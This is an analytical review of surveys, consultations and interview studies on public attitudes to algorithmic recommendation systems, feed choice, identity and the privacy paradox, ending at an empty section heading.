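*Algorithmic recommendation systems* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) reports a survey of a random sample of 1,006 adults who used the internet at least occasionally. The German polling company forsa conducted it in September 2020 for the project MeMo:KI ("Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence"). The questionnaire described recommendation systems as evaluating data about users and automatically suggesting products, services or contacts.

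Only 4% had never followed an algorithmic recommendation. Among people who shopped online, 84% had followed one at least rarely, and two-thirds of people on networks such as Facebook had accepted a suggested friend. Yet 67% considered such systems untrustworthy and 6% trustworthy. Only 23% thought that they save time, 19% that they give good guidance and 10% that they generally find the best result for the user.

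People can follow recommendations they distrust because a poor film suggestion wastes an evening at most, and because suggestions fill the screen whether or not users want them. Respondents may also have taken "trustworthy" to refer to the company's motives or its handling of data, which matter little to someone choosing a song.

Kieslich and colleagues report that 26% believed recommendation systems change users' preferences, meaning that the systems suggest what people should want as well as recommending things to them. Few surveys come so close to asking about a preference shift. The figure is somewhat uncertain because the accompanying chart doesn't show 26% for any statement. The chart shows 11% for the statement about preferences, but the text gives that share for people who think the systems treat everyone equally. The chart probably has its labels or values mixed up, and the text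 is more reliable because it spells out what the 26% believed. The text and chart agree that 67% distrust the systems.

Even taken at face value, the 26% is hard to interpret. Respondents rated how far the statement applied to recommendation systems "in general", so they may have been thinking of a teenager on Instagram, their own music habits or advertising. They didn't say how large the change was or whether they minded it. Someone who discovered jazz through a streaming service might agree with the statement and be grateful for the change. Kieslich and colleagues nevertheless listed the statement among questions about the systems' ethical quality, alongside transparency and equal treatment.

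The survey also asked which data such systems should take into account "to achieve the best possible result". For every type of data, fewer than a quarter of respondents approved of its use.

| Data about the user | Approve (%) | Undecided (%) | Disapprove (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and hobbies | 21 | 28 | 48 |
| Own consumption | 18 | 26 | 52 |
| Age and gender | 14 | 27 | 56 |
| Place of residence | 11 | 20 | 66 |
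| Income or job | 6 | 12 | 78 |
| Contacts' consumption | 4 | 10 | 82 |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 9 | 81 |
| Personal contacts | 2 | 10 | 84 |

A year earlier, most Germans in Kozyreva and colleagues' sample had found it acceptable for platforms to use age and gender, but in this survey 14% approved. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The earlier survey had no middle option, but that explains only part of the difference, because the total in the later survey would still have been 44% if everyone who was undecided or answered "don't know" had accepted the use of age and gender. The wording also differed, and people can find a practice acceptable without approving of it. Finally, the 2019 sample stopped at 65, whereas forsa's had no upper age limit, and older people tend to object more.

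In both surveys, Germans objected more to the use of data about their contacts and sexual orientation than data about what they buy or watch. This pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

Kieslich and colleagues take the rejection of personal data as a sign that many people don't understand these systems, which could not work without masses of it. Kozyreva and colleagues are more sympathetic, and cite computer science research from 2018 and 2020 in which recommendations kept their quality when the software used less data. If that holds widely, people who want film suggestions without a detailed record of their lives are asking for a different design, which may be feasible. That will depend on the service. A video site can suggest something reasonable from the last few videos watched, but an advertiser looking for people about to buy a car needs to know more.

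People who often followed recommendations were more favourable to every use of data. On a scale from 1 (total disapproval) to 5 (total approval), frequent users rated the use of their interests and hobbies 2.81 on average, against 2.18 for infrequent users. For sexual orientation, the averages were 1.59 and 1.33. Even for hobbies, then, frequent users leaned towards disapproval. Using recommendations may have made them more relaxed about data use, or they may use recommendations more because they were already relaxed about it.

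### Chronological and algorithmic feeds

More recent polls ask people to choose between a feed ranked by a recommendation system and one that shows the newest posts first. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one, but among the heaviest users 38% preferred the chronological feed and 44% the algorithmic one. On 30 August 2026, the Italian news article *Feed social* (Sky TG24, 2026) described a recent YouGov poll with apparently the same result.

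The six-point lead among heavy users could be due to chance. In a simple random sample, it would take roughly 900 heavy users to make chance an unlikely explanation, and they are only part of any national poll. The difference between heavy users and the public is less likely to be due to chance, since support for algorithmic feeds is 26% overall and 44% among the heaviest users.

Sky TG24 interprets the result as a sign that the heaviest users get used to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. If so, recommendation systems would have shifted people's preferences towards the systems themselves, but a poll taken at one moment cannot establish that. People who already enjoy algorithmic feeds presumably spend more time on them. Heavy users may also lean towards the algorithm partly because many of them are young. Sky TG24 notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked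 to age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while the public as a whole preferred chronological ones by 51% to 24%.

Asking people to choose between feeds also makes them look more hostile to algorithms than they are. YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* had respondents rate each kind of feed separately, and 76% called chronological display good. For algorithmic display, 48% called it good and 34% called it bad, so at least 24% liked both. YouGov told respondents that the algorithm considers a user's interests and behaviour, but not that some of the data might come from other companies or that the feed might influence what people want. Someone might prefer the newest posts first because they fear manipulation, or because they are tired of seeing outdated posts.

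Governments have begun to treat the choice as a matter of policy. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with a feature on algorithms in November 2026. The campaign group Teach Us Consent, which had pressed for it, now wants British users to have to opt in before a recommendation system runs their feed. Former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand back the campaign, but their support doesn't show what the British public wants. Britons were almost evenly divided in 2019, when 51% found personalised social media feeds unacceptable.

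### Manipulation, and who is doing it

Pew has asked about manipulation in far more countries than the other surveys discussed so far. *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports on 37 countries, with 42,151 respondents in the 36 outside the United States. Most people said that social media leads to manipulation and division. Most also said that it informs people and gives them a voice in politics, so many respondents must have held both opinions.

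AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026) adds that 64% of American adults said social media harms democracy, one of the highest shares in the survey. This view had become more common in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier figures. It was more common in richer countries such as Canada and the UK than in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. The concern that Pew and the OAIC recorded in the United States and Australia may therefore be stronger than in much of the world, at least about politics.

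Concern about manipulation is not new. IT-Online reported that, in a Pew survey of 11 emerging economies, a median of 72% said technology had made people easier to manipulate with false information and rumours. Axios' *Fears of social media manipulation rock the developing world* (2019) reported from the same study that a median of 57% believed social media helps people have a meaningful voice in politics. Pew's 2022 survey also found that most people thought social media had made it easier to manipulate and divide people, according to PBS's *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations*.

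Perhaps few of these respondents were thinking of recommendation systems. The 2019 question was about false information and rumours, and Axios described the fear as politicians using social media to manipulate people. In this view, the manipulator is a candidate, a foreign government or a neighbour spreading a conspiracy theory, and the platform is where the manipulation happens. Rumours can also spread through chronological feeds or family group chats, which no algorithm ranks. Covert manipulation by a recommendation system would mean that the ranking itself steers people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, and someone could be very afraid of rumours without ever considering that.

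The Pew results bear indirectly on recommendation systems, because ranking determines which rumours spread. Someone who answers "yes" may have noticed that outrageous posts keep appearing. A more specific question could ask whether people are easier to manipulate because of what others post or because of how the platform chooses what to show.

### Teenagers and control

Concern about the influence of these systems on teenagers is especially common, because young people spend their formative years with them. In 2025 Euroconsumers, a European group of consumer organisations, surveyed 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. According to the Lisbon Council's summary, *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)*, 68% wanted more control over the content of their feeds and 56% were worried that social media platforms control their experience. Half recognised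 benefits, such as saving time and seeing relevant content.

In the same survey, 57% said that algorithms cause them to spend more time online than they intended. This is a more personal admission than agreeing that "people" are easy to manipulate. The teenagers can tell when they have stayed online longer than they meant to, but they are less able to judge why. Friends' messages, boredom and unfinished homework also keep people on their phones, and a question that mentions algorithms may lead respondents to blame them.

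Some 42% said that they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. This figure and the 68% who wanted more control add up to 110%, so at least one teenager in ten wanted more control but did not notice the algorithms. These teenagers may have been complaining more generally about seeing unwanted posts. As with covert tracking, a survey can reveal little about an influence that respondents don't notice.

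### Judging oneself and judging others

People tend to believe that the media influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. This matters for nearly every figure about manipulation, because most of the survey questions are about other people. Pew asked about "people", and MeMo:KI asked about "users".

People give milder answers when pollsters ask about their own lives. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a February and March poll of 2,177 American adult citizens, found that 35% thought social media had had a positive effect on their own lives, 30% a negative one and 32% neither. Smartphones were rated much better, with 65% reporting a positive effect. The contrast with the 64% of Americans who told Pew that social media harms democracy is consistent with the third-person effect but doesn't demonstrate it, because both answers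 could be accurate. A platform might damage elections while helping most of its users keep in touch with relatives.

To measure the effect for recommendation systems, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents two matching questions, such as whether recommendations have changed their own preferences and whether they have changed other people's. The order of the questions would need to be random, since people who have just said that others are easily influenced may hesitate to say the same of themselves. If 80% then said that algorithms influence them less than they influence the typical user, at least 30% would have to be mistaken, because only half of users can be below the median. The pollster could conclude this without measuring anyone's actual susceptibility.

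Confidence may make that error more likely in some groups. Younger people rate their own understanding of algorithms higher, but Chung (2026), in *Confident kids, cautious elders*, describes this as an advantage in confidence, not knowledge. People who are sure they understand a feed may also feel immune to it. The under-30s who preferred algorithmic feeds in YouGov's earlier poll might have been making an informed choice or overrating their ability to see through a feed, and the poll doesn't show which.

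In MeMo:KI, 26% of the German public thought that recommendation systems change users' preferences. If the third-person effect applies here, considerably fewer would say that the systems had changed their own preferences.

### Questions about identity

Neither Kozyreva and colleagues nor Kieslich and colleagues asked people whether recommendations had changed how they saw themselves. The findings from Pew, YouGov and Euroconsumers described above do not directly concern identity either. The closest questions are about preferences, control, mood or the use of sensitive facts, none of which necessarily reflects a person's sense of self.

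Changes in preference are often trivial. Someone who starts buying oat milk after seeing it recommended probably still sees themselves as the same person. Some preferences, though, are tied to identity, as when a person begins to think of themselves as a vegan or a gamer. MeMo:KI's question covered both kinds and did not distinguish between them.

Questions about control come closer to measuring concern about identity manipulation, which is defined partly by a lack of consent. But the 56% of teenagers who worried that platforms control their experience may have been thinking of unwanted videos, time limits or advertisements, and a person can feel controlled by a feed and still have a firm view of who they are. A more serious problem for surveys is that a feed might gradually change a person's self-image while they still feel entirely free.

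Survey questions about mood or the overall effect on one's life measure whether people feel better or worse, so they can miss a change in identity. A question about mood would detect that a teenager feels miserable after an hour of looking at posts about other people's holidays, a harm that may pass by morning. It would miss that another teenager has come to define herself by an illness because her feed kept showing her content about it, if she feels happier for having found a community.

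Some people say that their feed "understands" them or knows them better than they know themselves. A survey question about this would measure how well the recommendations match a person's current self-image. Like the companies' own behavioural data, it could not show whether the system had learned the person's tastes or changed them.

Identity manipulation can also work through profiling, when a company treats someone as a certain type of person. Survey questions about sensitive information come close to measuring attitudes to this. In Germany, 71% objected to platforms using information about their sexual orientation for personalised advertising, while 68% of Americans found it acceptable for platforms to use their personality traits. These answers show which kinds of classification people resent, but not whether anyone has come to believe the classification.

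Asking people "Have recommendations changed how you see yourself?" would measure their worry and the changes they are aware of. It would fail to measure influence in the cases that matter most, because a person whose self-image had shifted slowly might remember having always been that way. Asking the same people to describe themselves every few months would avoid relying on memory, but it would not show whether the feed, a new school or growing up had caused a change.

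## What users say in consultations and interviews

Open questions let people raise complaints that pollsters did not think to ask about. In 2020 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, asked two open questions about recommendation systems as a small part of its public consultation on the Digital Services Act, then a planned law on online platforms. The consultation ran from June to September and drew 2,863 valid responses, including from citizens, companies, lobby groups and civil society organisations.

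Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed the answers to two questions together. The first was whether people could get enough information about why a platform had recommended something to them, and the second was what measures recommendation systems needed.

### Answers to the EU's consultation

Most answers were only a few sentences long, and Ruohonen used Google Translate for those in languages other than English. Ruohonen sorted the answers into categories and counted them, reread them to group related complaints into themes, and then compared the themes with what the new law required. For each claim, the paper cites the relevant row of the Commission's public spreadsheet, so anyone can check it. But the paper has one author and reports no check by a second reader, so the categories depend on one person's judgement.

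Of the 641 respondents who said whether they had enough information, 583 said they lacked it and 58 said they had some or enough. These 641 people account for only 22% of all responses. Those who had looked for explanations often found them vague, hard to understand or available only in English. Some had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and complained that companies never supplied the data behind their recommendations. Others had refused consent and still received personalised advertisements.

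Many respondents used strong language, calling recommendations creepy, mysterious and dangerous. One said the process "scares me a bit, to be honest". Ruohonen cites two responses comparing tracking to spying, one saying that unknown parties rob people of their personal details, and one calling tracking "espionage on a very large scale". These examples show how strongly some people felt, but not how many felt that way. At least 23 respondents correctly suspected that platforms drew on their browsing and search histories. Others were convinced that their phones listened to their conversations.

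According to Ruohonen, many respondents said they were immune to influence, though the paper cites only six. Some trusted their own expertise or pointed out that they always chose what to click, and some considered the advertisements a joke. They may be right, but people who had been successfully and covertly manipulated would also feel that they had chosen freely. The third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence others more than oneself, would produce the same answers.

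Respondents also complained that recommendations were bad. People who worked in alcohol treatment kept seeing content about drinks, and someone who had been to a jazz concert then saw advertisements for insurance. Ruohonen suggests that this poor accuracy is a reason to doubt how severe the harms are in practice. The argument is strongest against the fear that a system exploits each person's weaknesses, because the system would have to know what they are. It is weaker against the fear of propaganda, because a feed can spread a false story without knowing much about its readers. Some of the most upsetting recommendations were also accurate. One respondent's mother, who was dying of cancer, received a stream of advertisements for miracle workers, coffins and burials.

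The next table gives Ruohonen's count of the harms and threats respondents named. One row combines complaints about three existing EU laws. Privacy is not in the table because Ruohonen treated it as a separate theme.

| Harm or threat | Answers |
|---|---|
| Disinformation, misinformation and hate speech | 697 |
| Illegal, harmful or offensive content or goods | 41 |
| Bias and discrimination by algorithms | 31 |
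| Damage to democracy and elections, polarisation | 26 |
| Engagement, amplification and appeals to emotion | 21 |
| Market power of big technology companies | 21 |
| Infringement of copyright and other intellectual property | 20 |
| Commercial promotion and priority in rankings | 16 |
| Failure of existing EU laws | 13 |
| Radicalisation and extremism | 11 |
| Consumerism and climate change | 1 |

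Disinformation and hate speech account for 78% of the entries. Ruohonen found several identical answers on this subject, in English and especially in German and French, and suspects that an online campaign supplied the text. Hundreds of other answers were unique, so the concern did not come from a campaign alone. The figure of 697 is a count of submissions, and some of the people who sent them may only have copied a paragraph. Nobody seems to have campaigned about bias or radicalisation, so those concerns may look rarer by comparison than they were.

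The consultation had nearly twice as many respondents as the OAIC's survey of Australians, but it is much weaker evidence of public opinion. Respondents had to know about the consultation and be interested enough in technology policy to write something, so people who were content with their recommendations had little reason to take part. More volunteers would not correct this bias. Ruohonen acknowledges that the responses may not represent Europeans as a whole and that this could explain some of the scepticism, although the paper's summary refers to what "Europeans" think. The counts also do not separate citizens from companies.

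The table has no category for identity, perhaps because hardly anyone raised the subject or because the few who did were counted in other categories. Respondents had little reason to raise it, since one question was about information, the other was about remedies, and neither was about what recommendations had done to them. When respondents wrote about manipulation, they mostly meant manipulation of "the masses", elections and political opinion. The complaints closest to identity came from people whom a company had misread, such as a person with no interest in women who received advertisements for mail-order brides.

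Apart from transparency, respondents most often asked for a choice over whether to have algorithmic recommendations at all. The Digital Services Act later required the largest platforms to offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Some respondents wanted to ban recommendation systems outright.

### Reactions to seeing the data

People who answered the consultation mostly had to guess what companies knew about them. In *What do they know about me?* by Rao, Schaub and Sadeh (2015), eight graduate students looked up their own advertising profiles on pages where Google, Yahoo and BlueKai, a marketplace for advertising data, showed what they had linked to each student's browser.

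Two of the BlueKai profiles had about 570 entries each, and one listed about 300 groceries and household products that the person it described had bought offline. Another recorded an interest in bone, joint and muscle pain. The man it described had been in pain since an accident and had not told other people the details. He thought that guessing this from a few searches and adding it to a profile was much like telling others.

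All the profiles had errors, which generally did not bother the students. One student's BlueKai profile listed her income as above $350,000. She was unconcerned until she reached a correct entry about an over-the-counter medicine. "Now I am scared," she said. Later she wondered whether companies added mistakes on purpose so that people would not worry.

Rao and colleagues then showed a sample profile to 100 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 85% agreed that they were concerned about how companies might use their data, 77% about the level of detail, 75% about the combining of data from several sources, and 73% each about the amount of data and its sensitivity. Each statement began with "I am concerned", and people tend to agree with statements they are given, so the percentages are probably somewhat high. The sample also had four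 men for every woman and an average age of 28.

After giving their ratings, 71 participants chose to look up their own profiles, although it would earn them nothing extra. This is better evidence of interest than the ratings. Of the 51 who described their reaction, 23 found errors and only 3 called the profile accurate. Most of those with empty or mistaken profiles felt relieved, and only 2 worried that an error might harm them. Their relief makes sense if the profile is only used to choose advertisements, but not if a lender or an employer relies on the same entries.

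*'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (Arias-Cabarcos, Khalili and Strufe, 2022) reports an April 2021 study of the data that other companies send to Facebook. The researchers recruited 100 British Facebook users on Mechanical Turk and described the task as a study of Facebook use, without mentioning privacy, to discourage answers meant to make participants look good. Participants answered a questionnaire, opened "Off-Facebook Activity", an earlier version of the setting that Meta is now withdrawing, and then answered many of the same questions.

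Before opening the tool, 92% of participants knew that Facebook collected data for advertising, but 85% had never heard of the tool itself, which was more than a year old. The six participants who donated their data had an average of 425 companies on their lists. Afterwards, 67% said something in the tool had surprised them, most often the amount of tracking. Banking apps were a particular shock. "If I can trust anyone, it should be my bank," wrote one participant whose bank had an app that reported to Facebook. In the EU's consultation, a respondent had wondered whether a bank had told an ebook seller about a purchase, and the British participants' lists make that kind of suspicion more plausible.

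The researchers asked participants to name three feelings. Of the 275 words they collected, 58% were negative and 20% positive, and "surprised" was the most common. Comfort with data collection fell moderately. Scores on a general scale of privacy concern rose only from 5.97 to 6.06 out of 7, probably because they had little room to rise. More than 80% of participants said they were now more likely to change their privacy settings, though the study did not check whether they did.

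The paper's title overstates the shock in one respect. Of the 77 participants whose guesses could be compared with the number of companies on their screens, 40% had guessed too low, so most had not underestimated the tracking. Nearly half of the sample had a background in IT, which may have made their guesses better than most people's would be. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing the tool, so repetition alone could account for part of the change in comfort.

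Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of Google's My Activity page, which left users less concerned and more aware of the benefits. That page shows what people did on Google's own services, whereas the Facebook tool lists what other companies reported. A student in the American interviews made the same distinction. He did not mind a phone company knowing his phone plan or a pharmacy knowing his purchases, but he objected to a third party combining that information. The OAIC's survey found a similar pattern among Australians.

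Privacy comes up much less when researchers ask about recommendations without showing people any data. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues interviewed 40 people recruited on Reddit for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021). Most described recommendations as useful, helpful or convenient, and only a few complained about lost privacy and too many advertisements. They might well have answered like the British participants if they had looked at a list of 425 companies.

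Nearly all of this research concerns people in Europe, North America and Australia. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people in China who used platforms that recommend restaurants and other local services, and 10 who worked on such systems. The practitioners had made various efforts to protect privacy, but the users considered these efforts insufficient.

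### What people think the algorithm is doing

A folk theory is a user's informal explanation of how an algorithm works. Bucher (2016) collected people's stories about encountering Facebook's algorithms and called the way people imagine these algorithms the "algorithmic imaginary". She argued against treating it as simply a false belief. One good reason is that people act on what they believe about a feed, and the system learns from their actions.

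Ghori and colleagues heard several examples of users trying to influence their recommendations. One man without a cat avoided searching for cat food for a friend because he expected the search to affect his recommendations. Another participant picked the opposite of what the system suggested so that it would register a preference for the news channel MSNBC over Fox News. Both relied on the most common folk theory, that the more people engage with something, the more of it they will see. The theory is roughly correct, and acting on it made their profiles either less accurate or more accurate.

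Other folk theories are about platforms' motives, which are harder to check. In the EU's consultation, one respondent who had watched videos about climate change started getting recommendations for videos denying it, and concluded that platforms spread propaganda. Another got misogynist videos after watching feminist ones. A ranking formula that weights replies heavily could produce the same feeds without anybody intending it, because people often reply to posts that make them angry.

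Several theories concern whose videos get seen. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American users of TikTok, whose main feed, the For You page, shows mostly videos by strangers. From the interviews they developed the "Identity Strainer Theory", the belief that TikTok's algorithm works like a strainer, letting some social identities through and holding others back. Users who believe this expect the algorithm to reproduce the race and gender inequalities outside the app.

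Later research found similar beliefs among other groups. For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross surveyed 627 British TikTok users and found that those marginalised by gender, sexuality, disability or ethnicity often felt censored. The 2024 version of the paper defines censorship as either the removal of a video or its suppression by the recommendation system. Users would find suppression hard to tell from bad luck, because they cannot know how many people would have seen a video under a different ranking. The suspicion has some basis, since journalists have uncovered bias in both automated and human moderation on TikTok, but a survey of what people feel cannot measure how much suppression takes place.

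*Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025) draws on interviews with 10 Black femme TikTok creators, meaning Black women and others who present as feminine. They said the platform pushes them into "controlling narratives", stereotypes of Black women that the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins analysed. This adds to the strainer theory, because a creator can be highly visible and still feel misrepresented if only the stereotyped videos spread.

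*We're not all construction workers* (2024) found a similar mixture among viewers, in interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59. They had worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but they kept seeing videos that were violent, relied on stereotypes or made assumptions about the language they spoke. The study uses the term "compression" for this reduction of a varied group of people to a few images.

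Stereotypes in a feed could affect how people see themselves, which would be a form of identity manipulation. The people in these studies noticed the stereotypes and objected to them, so they presumably did not believe them about themselves. Interviews about unfair treatment, like surveys, would probably have missed anyone who had gradually come to believe them.

### Being recognised by a feed

The best evidence that people enjoy being recognised by a feed comes from *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022). In early 2021, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students (18 of them women) at three Californian colleges and universities about TikTok's For You page. Most believed that the algorithm had learned who they were from what they watched. One was delighted to see "everything from the corners of my mind", and another concluded that "the algorithm is just you".

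Participants liked feeds that covered many sides of them and kept up with changes. One who had gone through a Disney phase at 16 was sick of still seeing Disney on her Instagram page, and used it less and less. Lee and colleagues describe this as the discomfort of being shown a former self. Another participant, a Mexican woman who had struggled to learn Spanish, found videos by "no sabo kids", people who love Mexican culture but don't speak Spanish well. She never spoke to them, but she was glad to find so many.

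A few participants felt uncomfortable when the feed catered to interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack foods, because it reminded them of habits they wished they did not have. Some thought they had little control over what the system learned, since it drew on what they watched without thinking. One described the algorithm as someone who would give you whatever you want to "keep you there".

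The interviewers asked participants to describe the algorithm as if it were a person, which probably explains some of the talk about people-pleasers and mind-readers. All the participants were also still active on TikTok, and people who disliked their feed or found that it didn't suit them were more likely to have left.

The students were irritated by an outdated feed, which seems to contradict Rao and colleagues' finding that people were relieved when their advertising profiles were wrong. The difference may lie in who uses the information. People rarely see their advertising profile, and a mistake in it makes them harder to track. They look at their feed every day, so a mistake there spoils something they enjoy and can also feel like a remark about them. One person interviewed by Ghori and colleagues had taken a recommendation as a judgement and gone through old status updates to work out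 "why Facebook thinks I am depressed".

In *For You, or For"You"?*, Simpson and Semaan (2021) interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ users and found that the For You page supported and reaffirmed their identities but also violated them. They call the violations "algorithmic exclusion". A second paper by the same researchers, with Andrew Hamann, also has 16 participants and probably draws on the same interviews, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

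The University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok* describes a bisexual woman who had struggled with her identity and found validation in TikTok's LGBTQ community. A Black student reached "gay TikTok" but found it almost entirely white. An Indigenous participant enjoyed videos by people from tribal communities, but then got videos by people appropriating her culture. Participants felt they could never relax, because a stray click or too long on the wrong video might change their whole feed.

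According to News Is Out (2024), the Trevor Project, an American organisation that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, found that they felt most "safe and understood" on TikTok. The article also cites a 2022 review which concluded that social media may support LGBTQ young people's mental health, partly by helping them manage their identities, but warned that the evidence was weak.

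Some people say their feed revealed or even shaped who they are. In *Coming Out through Algorithms*, Heggestad describes posts and personal essays with titles such as "TikTok Thinks I'm Gay", which suggests that the algorithm recognised the author's sexuality, perhaps before the author did, and "TikTok Made Me Gay", which suggests that it was a cause. Heggestad objects that such stories give the technology too much credit and neglect everything else that contributed.

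These users cannot know what they would have realised without the app, so asking them cannot settle the question. Many are grateful, which makes "manipulation" an odd word for what happened to them, but being grateful afterwards does not mean they agreed in advance to let a company guess their sexual orientation. If anyone else saw that guess, it could endanger someone who lives with a hostile family or in a country that punishes homosexuality.

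*The For You Effect*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, combined interviews with diaries, which rely less on memory, in a study of seven young women who used TikTok. The women felt they had trained their feeds over time but did not fully control them. The thesis concludes that the feed reflects existing interests, strengthens what already feels meaningful and introduces new norms, so that self-perception and the platform's influence become intertwined. This is plausible, but the study had only seven participants and no comparison with people who don't use TikTok, so it cannot show how much of any change came from the feed.

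### How many suspect deliberate steering

Interviews with people who feel suppressed or manipulated can make suspicion look more common than it is. Maragh-Lloyd, Stoldt and colleagues (2025), in *They're trying to influence me to gain the more acceptable viewpoint*, used 29 interviews and a survey of 1,100 people to study how politically engaged social media users understood personalisation on political topics. Most saw it as a platform function meant to deliver relevant information. A small but vocal number claimed that the algorithms serve an ideological agenda and do not personalise at all.

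Politically engaged users probably think more about political bias, so the general public may be even less likely to suspect an ideological agenda. This fits with the German survey, in which far more people distrusted recommendation systems than thought the systems change preferences.

Suspicion of commercial motives is much more common than suspicion of ideological ones. Many of Ghori and colleagues' interviewees assumed that platforms promote what advertisers pay for, and one said that personalisation was "just for their benefit". People with this view may believe that platforms steer them deliberately, but towards a purchase or more viewing. A feed designed only for those purposes could still change how people see themselves, so the rarity of ideological suspicion does not establish how often that happens.

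Teenagers spend a lot of effort working out what TikTok's algorithm rewards. But the teenagers in *Strategic Knowledge*, a report by the American research institute Data & Society, did not raise critical questions about the people behind the algorithm when they shared their guesses. They discussed its incentives as if these were facts of nature, although TikTok employees decide what it rewards.

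## Whether people act on their privacy concerns

People can complain about tracking to a pollster or interviewer without giving anything up, and many who complain go on to accept all cookies. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, cites an early experiment in which nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy. Almost 90% also agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public.

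Some commentators infer from people's behavior that they do not care much about privacy. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) calls this the "behavior valuation argument". Its proponents argue that actions show what people value and that people trade away their data for very little, and they often conclude that governments should regulate less. If they are right, most of the four in five Americans who told Pew they were concerned about how companies use their data do not care enough to justify a law.

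### Small rewards and small obstacles

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) reports three randomised tests run during a 2014 project to give Bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the first, the researchers asked students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered a random half of the students pizza in return. Of the students offered pizza, 2.5% protected their friends by entering only invalid addresses, compared with 5.3% of the others. The drop was about the same among students who had expressed more concern about privacy than most.

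The fall of more than half was from roughly 80 students to 40, in groups of about 1,500. About 95% gave a real address without being offered anything, which is stronger evidence against the idea that people care about privacy. But the request came through their own university, and people trust some institutions far more than others. In the OAIC's survey, 57% of Australians trusted education providers with personal information, compared with 3% for social media companies. The addresses also belonged to friends, so the test measured how carefully students treat their friends' privacy, which may differ from how they treat their own.

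To receive the Bitcoin, each student had to choose a digital wallet from a list, which the researchers put in random order. The wallets differed in how much they revealed to the public, to the intermediary company and to the government. When the wallet that best hid transactions from the public was listed first, 78% of students chose it, compared with 65% when it was lower down. The shares were 29% and 15% for the wallet that best hid transactions from the intermediary, and 12% and 8% for the one that best hid them from the government.

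Half of the students also saw extra information about these trade-offs. With this information, list order had less effect on whether students chose the wallet that best hid them from the public (8 points, down from 18). But the share choosing the wallet that best hid them from the intermediary also fell, from 38% to 19%, even when that wallet came first. In the journal version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude that more information does not stop people from going against their stated preferences.

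In the third test, students who read a reassuring text about encryption that was irrelevant to their choice were slightly less likely to avoid surveillance. The differences in Athey and colleagues' slides were one to four percentage points and could be due to chance.

According to Stanford News (2017), Athey concluded that people seem unwilling to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" to preserve their privacy. The wallet test also suggests that the students' choices are a poor measure of how much they value privacy, because the order of a list changed the choice of 13 in 100. This weakens the argument that people's behaviour shows how much they value privacy, which depends on a good measure.

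### What people pay and what they ask

People's choices between privacy and money also depend on how the options are presented. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave some people an anonymous $10 gift card and others a trackable $12 card, then let them swap. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that people tended to keep whichever card they had. According to Cofone, when people instead chose between the two cards, 58% took the $12 card if the $10 card was listed first, and 73% took it if it was listed first itself.

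Cofone also reports that, on average, people demanded 5.47 times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private, compared with a typical ratio of about 2.9 for other goods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the gap with prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. When tracking is the default, people see privacy as an extra and few buy it, but when privacy is the default, they see tracking as a loss and few accept the compensation offered. The low prices people pay for privacy today therefore partly reflect current defaults.

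In Cofone's own experiment, 357 Americans could take a $7 Starbucks voucher and let a website publish their name and favourite drink, take a $5 voucher and keep that information private, or put off the decision for a week and learn more about the website. In the comparison group, 53% took the $7 voucher, 25% took the $5 voucher and 22% waited. General indifference to privacy would not lead a quarter of participants to give up $2 to keep their name and favourite drink off a website.

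Two other groups faced a $1 penalty, one for waiting and the other for deciding at once. When waiting cost a dollar, 14% still waited. When deciding at once cost a dollar, 61% waited. Cofone concludes that people disclose mainly because they cannot judge the risk, and that temptation matters less. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a penalty for deciding at once is also a reward for waiting, which would attract people who care nothing for privacy. A cleaner comparison is between the 14% who paid to keep their options open and the 10% who paid to lock in privacy immediately, and that difference could be due to chance.

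People say they would pay more for privacy when no money changes hands. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, had 1,999 American users of AI assistants choose between hypothetical subscription plans. Zou calculated that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. The calculation excluded cases where respondents wanted neither plan, so it may overstate what people would spend.

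### Refusing when someone asks

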